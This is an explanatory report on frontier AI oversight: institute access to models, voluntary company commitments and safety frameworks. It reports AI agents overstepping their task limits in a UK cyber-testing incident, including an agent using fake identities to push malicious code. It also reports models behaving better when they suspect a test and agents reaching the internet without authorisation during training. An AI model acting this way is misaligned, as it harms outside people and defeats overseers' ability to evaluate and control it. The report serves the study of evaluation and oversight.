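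Testers' access affects how much a reassuring result shows. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a 2024 paper, argues that tests establish a lower bound on a model's abilities. Testers learn less when a model fails a task than when it succeeds, because a safeguard may have stopped it or they may have asked in the wrong way. Poor access therefore tends to make models look less capable than they are. Successes need checking too, because a high score doesn't always come from the skill that testers meant to measure. In July 2026 the UK institute reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber skills.

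Test results also depend on how many days testers have before release and how much computing power each attempt may use, which testers usually cap. The UK institute found that raising this cap changed how capable AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) appeared to be and how fast the most advanced models seemed to improve. A test with too little time or computing power can therefore underrate a model, even when the testers have every kind of access they want.

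Testers may also examine a version that the public never uses, because developers can keep changing a model until its release. In November 2025, the UK institute described one of the models it had studied as "a pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Results from a snapshot are useful, but someone still has to check that they hold for the final version.

Even a thorough test of the right version can't delay a release unless somebody with power over the release acts on the result. The UK institute, AISI, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company held its Mythos model back for four months, but that was Anthropic's own decision.

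### How much announcements reveal

The most detailed recent account of a government test exists because the test went wrong. In August 2026 the UK institute, AISI, disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) gives the number of models (seven), the number of runs (122) and the conditions. The testers had allowed the agents onto the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters, which AISI can do as a "trusted testing partner". Customers cannot buy the models in that configuration.

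Companies also announce outside tests, often in a system card, a document published with a model that describes its abilities, risks and testing. The documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the UK institute with finding vulnerabilities. That is better evidence of access than a statement that the institute took part, because testers need access to a system to find flaws in it. But a list of flaws doesn't show how long the testers had, or what they asked for and didn't get.

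The number of runs is worth publishing because bad behaviour can be rare. In AISI's tests, nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 included actions outside the task, and so did one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose that these are the models' true rates, and that a tester has time for only ten runs with each:

| Model | Rate in AISI's tests | Chance of seeing nothing wrong in 10 runs | Chance of seeing nothing wrong in 100 runs |
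|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 in 43 | 10% | Almost zero |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 in 35 | 75% | 6% |

The 75% is 34/35 raised to the tenth power. A tester with ten runs would probably catch Mythos 5 and miss GPT-5.6 Sol, and could then truthfully announce that an evaluation of Sol had found no such behaviour. The calculation treats the runs as independent, but they weren't quite, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

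### The UK institute's July incident

The agents' task was to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. It caught the problem through general security monitoring, because nobody had built a system to watch these tests as they ran. In some runs, AISI had also set the task up wrongly, so that success appeared to require going beyond the task. Those errors don't fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes did the same with correct instructions.

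AISI wrote that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. An overseer that tests dangerous abilities needs both deep access to the models and the ability to contain them. AISI had the access, which many overseers lack, but its containment had not kept up with the models.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. It could then resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British government, helped with the work. Counting evaluations would make the pause look like a loss of capacity, but the institute was probably better able to test dangerous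 models afterwards. The evidence for this comes mostly from AISI, which also said it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

### The access dispute of September and October 2026

While AISI was rebuilding its test environment, it lost access to some of the newest models. On 9 September, Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time. Ruberry, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), described this as the company declining to submit its model. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access.

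On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

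A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. This is a reasonable concern if a new model can find weaknesses in those systems. The official also said that US review had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy hadn't previously kept the UK institute out of Anthropic's pre-release tests.

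On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had withheld by 9 September, at least 32 days before the reversal became public. The Telegraph reported only that companies were free to share their models. Developers still had to decide to share them, and the institute needed time to run its tests.

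The institute had no legal power to insist on access when the White House asked Anthropic to interrupt it. The request was not a legal order, but Anthropic appears to have complied. The company had good reason to take the request seriously, since the government had used export controls earlier in the year to block foreign access to its models.

Formal agreements made little difference. The British and American institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, but the White House still asked companies to hold models back.

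Access based on goodwill still has some value. It had allowed the institute to test several important models before release, and in this case the White House relented within weeks. The institute also kept publishing, reporting on 28 September that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models. The institute mainly lost the chance to examine new models before release, when developers can still fix problems.

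A British law requiring access would give the institute a stronger claim, but it might not settle a dispute like this one. If the US government told an American company to wait and the British government told it to give the institute access, the company would have to choose which government to follow.

### American testing becomes less public

The request to withhold models came after the United States had spent months increasing its control over who could see new models first. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up the voluntary review of new models. It also told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models. According to Budd (2026), the NSA's director decides when it is appropriate to share the assessments with developers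 and researchers. A company could therefore hand over a model without learning everything the government found.

The review is voluntary in law, but it isn't clear how free companies feel to refuse it. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which ChinaTechNews.com republished. The administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official said that the government does not approve releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company may follow a request even if it doesn't need formal approval.

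A week after the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had halted the US institute's public reports. Senator Budd sent a letter of objection, dated 26 June, to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. Cairncross's office later asked companies to withhold models from Britain.

Budd cited the institute's tests of Chinese models as an example of useful public work. By reporting serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, the institute had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. In May it had also published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

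Since the reported halt, the institute has published findings on at least two models, both Chinese. NIST lists its assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. In July the American and British institutes published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, which they found less capable at cyber tasks than the leading closed American models. The halt may have been temporary or may have applied mainly to American models, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

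These two reports are also weak evidence that the US institute still has good access to American developers. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, so anyone can download the model and test it without permission. The joint reports the two institutes published in late 2024 were better evidence because they covered pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Fewer public reports don't necessarily mean less testing. At one stage the UK institute had tested 22 models but published only two detailed evaluations, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. It had made 1.8 million attempts to break the models' safeguards or get them to do illicit tasks. Anyone who judged its capacity by those two reports would have missed nearly all of this work. The US institute could also be testing more than it publishes now, since NIST still assigns it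 to lead unclassified evaluations.

Outsiders can't distinguish an institute that tests models privately from one that has stopped testing them. The halt in publications is weak evidence about what the institute's staff can do, and stronger evidence that they don't control what happens to their findings. Staff departures are a better reason to think that the institute's capacity has fallen.

### Do developers fix what testers find?

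Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. This is good evidence that its testers had useful access, but a developer can learn about a vulnerability and leave it in place. To show that testing changed a model, someone has to report what the developer did next.

An institute with no power to give orders can still get problems fixed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The same month, the UK institute described its own voluntary work with OpenAI and Anthropic on model security. These examples are probably more favourable than is typical, since a company has more reason to publicise a quick repair than a warning it ignored.

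Confirming that a developer has fixed a model's tendency to behave badly is harder than confirming that a software flaw is fixed, which testers can check by repeating the attack. After the July incident, Anthropic did its own analysis of why Mythos 5 acted as it did. Both Anthropic and the institute found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models noticing that they were being tested.

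The newer models' improvement could come from better training, which should carry over to ordinary use. But the test scores would look the same if the models behaved well only because they recognised the test, and in that case they might behave worse when they believe their actions are real.

### Models that recognise tests

Hiding a test from a capable model is difficult. In an experiment that the AI Security Institute described in April 2026, staff put an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on their research platform. They had tried to conceal from the agent where it was running, but it still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

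Models can also believe that they are in a test when their actions affect real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July evaluation as a simulation to find out why the agent had attacked outsiders. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. This mistaken belief does not fully excuse the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved in similar ways, though less often or less clearly.

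Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour should be interpreted more cautiously, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. A failed safety test can therefore be more informative than a passed one, and an announcement that a model passed is hard to interpret unless readers know how realistic the test was.

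Testers with access to a model's reasoning may notice that it suspects a test, which they could easily miss if they saw only its actions. But this access helps only up to a point. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with reasons that didn't hold up, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make models harder to monitor.

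## Do companies keep the commitments they sign?

Outside testers usually need a developer's permission to examine its unreleased models, so much of AI oversight depends on what developers have promised. The most notable sets of promises are the White House commitments of 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Companies have kept some of these promises and broken others, and in many cases outsiders can't tell whether a promise has been kept.

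| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 | 16, then 4 more | 6 |
| Promises | Eight, including testing, security and public reporting | Eight, to set out in a published safety framework | Four, on internal controls, audits and board oversight |
| Deadline | None | Paris summit, February 2025 | Auditors by 31 December 2026, other steps in January 2027 |
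| Who checks | Nobody | No outside body named | Auditors that the companies hire |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None announced |

The three lists contain 42 signatures but only 26 companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed all three. In the text that the UK government announced in Seoul, companies also restated most of the 2023 commitments, such as outside testing and protection for model weights, before adding new ones. The number of signatures can therefore grow partly because the same companies repeat earlier promises.

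### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Their eight promises ranged from red-teaming (attacking their own models to find weaknesses) to supporting work on problems such as climate change. The promises applied immediately and would last until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The White House created no system for monitoring whether the companies kept them.

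In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 companies had done. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 to show that it met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team then settled their disagreements.

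The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did much better on some promises than on others:

| Promise | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% | 14 |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | 1 |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 1 |
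| Share information about risks | 53% | 2 |
| Red-team models | 35% | 2 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 3 |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | 0 or 1 |

The last row has two figures because the study gives Palantir no marks for protecting model weights in its text but full marks in its detailed table. This promise has the lowest average with either score.

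The highest average is misleading because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got full marks for a promise that did not apply to them. Without that promise, the overall average falls from 53% to 47%.

### From signing to practice

The same data can produce four very different answers to the question of how many companies are on board:

| What a tracker could count | Companies, out of 16 |
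|---|---|
| Signed the commitments | 16 |
| Published something about what their models can do | 16 |
| Met every promise on paper | 0 |
| Showed evidence of red-teaming their own models | 7 |

Publishing something is an easy test, because a company that sells a model has good reason to describe what it can do. Requiring a company to meet every promise is harsh, since missing one point is enough to fail, and no company got the point for helping citizens to understand AI. But OpenAI also missed four other points. Anthropic got full marks on five of the eight promises, and no company did so on more.

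The most useful finding for judging practice is that seven companies had published evidence of internal red-teaming. They were Nvidia and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine signatories had published no such evidence. Only five companies, all Forum members, met the stricter standard of publishing safety evaluations.

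The leading developers that signed did test their models, but most of the other signatories did not. Forum membership therefore predicted which companies tested far better than signing did. Some of the other signatories may have had little to test, because the commitments covered only new models more powerful than those already on the market or, in the September version, more powerful than the company's own best model.

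A government overseer would probably care most whether companies shared information with it. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because they belonged to a consortium that the US institute had set up. Only seven got the point for a forum that shared information about risks. Just two of the 16, OpenAI and Anthropic, could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US institute access to their models.

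These numbers don't show that the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already working in ways that fit the commitments.

### What companies may do without publishing it

The study may underrate companies that did what they promised but didn't publicize it. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, committed them to publish anything. A company may not want to describe how it protects its model weights, because the details could help a thief, and it may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. Researchers can also miss documents that a company has taken down or that are hard to find on its website.

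The scores give a rough idea of how much unpublished work matters. Companies averaged 64% on public reporting, where staying silent breaks the promise, and 41% on the other promises, excluding the labelling of audio and images. Unpublished work could well explain some of that gap, although the promises also differ in difficulty. It is a weaker excuse for the 64% itself, because those promises were to report publicly. Companies could withhold safety evaluations that would be irresponsible to disclose, but that is unlikely to explain why 11 of the 16 published none.

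In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä wrote directly to the first seven signatories. Six replied, and they had good reason to mention any unpublished work. She found progress on red-teaming and labelling, but less on sharing information and public reporting. Wang and colleagues say her findings largely agree with their own.

Public evidence can also make a company look more compliant than it is. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other conduct conflicted with the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual abuse material. Nobody confirmed that the companies' published accounts were true.

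So 53% probably underestimates how much companies did, but we can't say by how much. It is a better estimate of how much outside overseers could hold them to, because overseers can't check actions that companies don't disclose. Anthropic has a web page listing each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken, which suggests that disclosure doesn't have to be difficult.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

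The Seoul pledge was easier to check because signatories committed to produce a safety framework by the Paris summit. The 16 original signatories were more international than the White House group and included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

The companies promised to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds and what they would do if a model crossed one. They also promised to keep improving these methods, assign staff and resources to the work, be open about progress, and explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". Their boldest promise was not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company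 chose its own thresholds and could change its approach if it published its reasons.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that had published a safety framework by March 2025, about a month after the deadline. Ten of the original 16 signatories had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, though xAI's was a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR listed both separately from the full frameworks. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published none. At most ten companies therefore met the February deadline in full, or 12 if partial documents count.

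The commitment required more than publishing a framework. On 19 February, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, released grades for the 16 companies in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Six had publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, and ten had not. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

METR's list had only six companies without a full framework, so about four must have published one that The Midas Project judged incomplete. Meta and xAI were two of them. Even the six companies whose frameworks covered every part did not cover them very well. The Midas Project found risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It also found strengths, such as the attention several companies gave to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

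The grades are one campaigning group's opinion, and other reviewers might have been more generous. But whether a company such as Mistral had published a framework is a simpler, factual question, and at least six of the 16 companies had missed the deadline to do so.

### What has changed since Seoul

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts Nvidia, Magic, 01.AI and MiniMax as later signatories. Of these four, only Nvidia and Magic had frameworks by March 2025. Their addition raised the number of signatories from 16 to 20 but lowered the share with a framework from 63% to 60%.

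Companies can keep a safety framework while weakening what it promises. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached set danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). A count of signatures or frameworks would not have shown this change, because all four companies still had both.

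Whether these companies broke the Seoul pledge is debatable. A commitment to pause development is close to the boldest promise they made there. But the pledge let them revise their approach if they explained the change, so a company could remove the strictest limit in its framework, publish its reasons and argue that it had kept the pledge.

The index has its own weaknesses. Seven outside reviewers, several of them prominent critics of the industry, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents. Four companies did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral, which received a failing grade, told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. These are good reasons to be cautious about the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing a company's old framework with its new one.

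### The Joint Commitment of 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the latest pledge after a meeting with President Trump. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier pledges, were not among the signatories. The pledge followed reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight. Together with other press accounts, it suggests that each company promised:

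- Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, run by staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems.
- Internal reviews of whether those controls work.
- Assessments by independent auditors.
- An independent committee at board level to review reports on the controls.

The companies said they would work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This promise is more specific than most of those made in 2023, because an outsider can recognise a breach if a victim reports it.

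Trump called the agreement "morally binding". He said the companies would be "policing each other" because they would suffer if something went wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have some reason to expose each other's failures, but they can't see inside each other's systems, and they share an interest in avoiding stricter rules.

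Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the administration announced no way to enforce the agreement. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive their customers.

Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he named no members. The board would be separate from the committees inside each company.

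The main step since then came in early December, when the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set a deadline for hiring an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadline as 31 December and reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, citing the White House, reports that the standards are due by 31 January 2027 (*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*, 2026). Both December reports that name the companies list SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI.

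It is too early to judge whether the companies will keep this pledge, but its dates make it easier to check than the 2023 pledge. On 1 January, a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor. Counting six names would not show how thorough the audits were, though.

It is also unclear whether the auditors will be independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the audit promise a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is reasonable. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but in the United States a public regulator inspects those auditors. AI auditors do not yet have such a regulator.

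### Are broken promises still useful?

Defenders of voluntary pledges can accept most of this record and still argue that the pledges were worthwhile. In their view, a pledge establishes what a responsible company does, gives critics a standard to apply, and prepares the way for laws.

The Seoul pledge offers some support for the claim about norms. Several companies had begun publishing safety frameworks in 2023, before the summit, and would probably have had one without the pledge. But by March 2025 twelve companies had one, including firms as different as Naver, G42 and Amazon. The pledge gave them a common format and a deadline, and it probably led to some of those frameworks. The retreat from promises to pause suggests that such norms can weaken when the promises become hard to keep. The chemical industry's safety pledge is another reason for caution, because its early members improved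 more slowly than other firms.

The case that pledges give critics a standard they can use is stronger. Wang and colleagues took their indicators directly from the White House commitments, and The Midas Project graded companies on the promises they had made in Seoul. Without the pledges, both would have had to invent a standard, which the companies could have dismissed. Wang and colleagues also cite Kogen's finding that an older index of technology and telecommunications companies gave campaigners newsworthy information they could use.

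Vague wording makes it harder to judge whether companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues' two scorers, working separately, disagreed on 117 of 480 yes-or-no judgements, about a quarter, and vague wording was a main cause. Companies could also exploit this vagueness. Meta, for example, claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models. The researchers counted this as public reporting, but not as sharing information with other companies or governments. They recommend that future pledges state exactly what would count as keeping them, be tailored to each type of company, and require public reports on progress.

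There is less evidence that criticism changes what companies do. Max Tegmark told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, but he chairs the institute and has an interest in saying so. More than half of the companies now answer the survey. The Midas Project criticized Mistral and xAI in February 2025 for falling short of the Seoul pledge, and both received failing grades from the institute 17 months later. Those grades cover much more than the Seoul pledge, so they are only weak evidence that the earlier criticism had little effect.

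Pledges have helped prepare some laws. California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, much as the Seoul signatories had promised. But a pledge can also take the place of a law if politicians point to it as a reason to wait. Duball describes the 2026 agreement as a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked over AI bills and Trump opposes federal legislation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters after the signing that the agreement was "a start", and Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

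## Does a published safety framework restrain the company that wrote it?

A safety framework restrains a company if it makes the company do something it otherwise would not, such as delay a release or pay for stronger safeguards. There is some evidence of this from August 2026, when OpenAI tightened its controls on a model that it thought might have crossed one of its own thresholds. But companies write their own frameworks, judge whether their models have crossed the thresholds, and can change the rules.

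### From a named risk to a decision

A typical framework links a risk to a decision in five steps. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, deals with known types of chemical and biological weapons as follows:

- The risk is that people use a model to build such weapons and cause a catastrophe.
- The threshold is a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them.
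- Anthropic's staff test for this ability and write up the evidence in a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months with some parts removed.
- For models past the threshold, Anthropic applies a set of safeguards called ASL-3. They include automatic filters, controls on the trusted users who are exempt from the filters, and security measures against theft.
- The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

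Testing is the hardest step for outsiders to check. Anthropic does not name the tests or set a pass mark in the policy, because it does not think it can specify them in advance yet. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

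Anthropic has since redefined that threshold several times. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Since July, a steady pace of progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration. That is a coherent aim, but AI could do a large share of the company's research without crossing the threshold.

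Outside reviewers can criticise Anthropic's decisions but cannot block them. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February Risk Report on automated research, with access to some non-public material. Its original review concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk was very low. A company that gives a critic private information and accepts a public rebuke is under more scrutiny than one that only reports on itself. However, the policy requires an outside review in only two situations. One is when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits important information. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, asks for a review.

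### Twelve frameworks, different promises

METR counted twelve companies with a framework in December 2025, the same number as in March, although Anthropic and OpenAI had both revised theirs in between. It also recorded which elements each framework contained:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
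| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

This is more informative than a count of frameworks, but it still puts very different promises in the same category. METR credited all six companies below with conditions for halting deployment. Its extracts show what they had promised at the time:

| Company | When it would hold a model back |
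|---|---|
| Microsoft | It pauses development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk |
| Meta | It does not release a high-risk model, and stops development if it cannot reduce a critical risk |
| Amazon | It does not deploy a model past a threshold until it has appropriate safeguards |
| OpenAI | It does not deploy a "High" capability model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, but its leadership can accept whatever risk remains |
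| Google DeepMind | It gives examples of when a risk would be acceptable, such as when security matches that of similar models |
| xAI | It deploys a model that answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions and is dishonest less than half the time on a test |

xAI's promise would be the easiest of these six to check because it gives numbers, but a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would pass. Microsoft's promise is much stronger, but Microsoft decides what "sufficiently" means. Comparing frameworks therefore means asking both how strict a limit is and how easily an outsider could tell that the company had broken it.

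### What scorecards can see from outside

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers company conduct as well as documents. Its reviewers grade companies in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing, on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+). The July edition gave these results:

| Company | Has a published framework | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade | Overall score |
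|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No | D- | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | F | F | 0.33 |

The reviewers gave little credit for merely having a framework. xAI has one and got a D, one step above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have none. According to the institute, the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflect the rules they operate under. xAI lost marks because it had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

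The reviewers choose their own weights, and the institute publishes only their average grades, so readers can't see where they disagreed. One reviewer, Yi Zeng, also leads the AGILE Index of governments. A few indicators are the kind of count this index is supposed to improve on, including whether a company signed the Seoul commitments and whether it answered the institute's own survey.

The larger problem is that outside reviewers cannot mark a company down for incidents they have no way of knowing about. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. By then, AI agents at OpenAI had set up an unauthorised message board and reached the internet during training. OpenAI did not publicly disclose its part in the attack that followed until 21 July.

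Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI took a narrower approach in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. This is a better way to find out what each company has promised, because a good reputation or a generous survey answer can't offset vague wording. But a well-written framework would still score well if the company ignored it.

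### What the companies changed, and why

Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The 2025 changes were fairly small. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level of safeguards before it needed them. In May it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological threat involves many people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft by an employee.

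The February 2026 rewrite was a much bigger change. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, and to pause training if it lacked the necessary security. Under the new one, it promises to delay a model in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
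- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless, even though Anthropic gives that situation as its reason for the change. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but this does not commit it to doing so.

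In return, the new policy added the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed both as gains in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change.

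The disagreement depends partly on whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise under pressure. If not, the company gave up little by dropping it and gained some transparency. But a promise that a company is reluctant to keep can still be useful, because breaking it in public is embarrassing. Anthropic removed that incentive before any race had forced it to choose whether to keep the promise, and it acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

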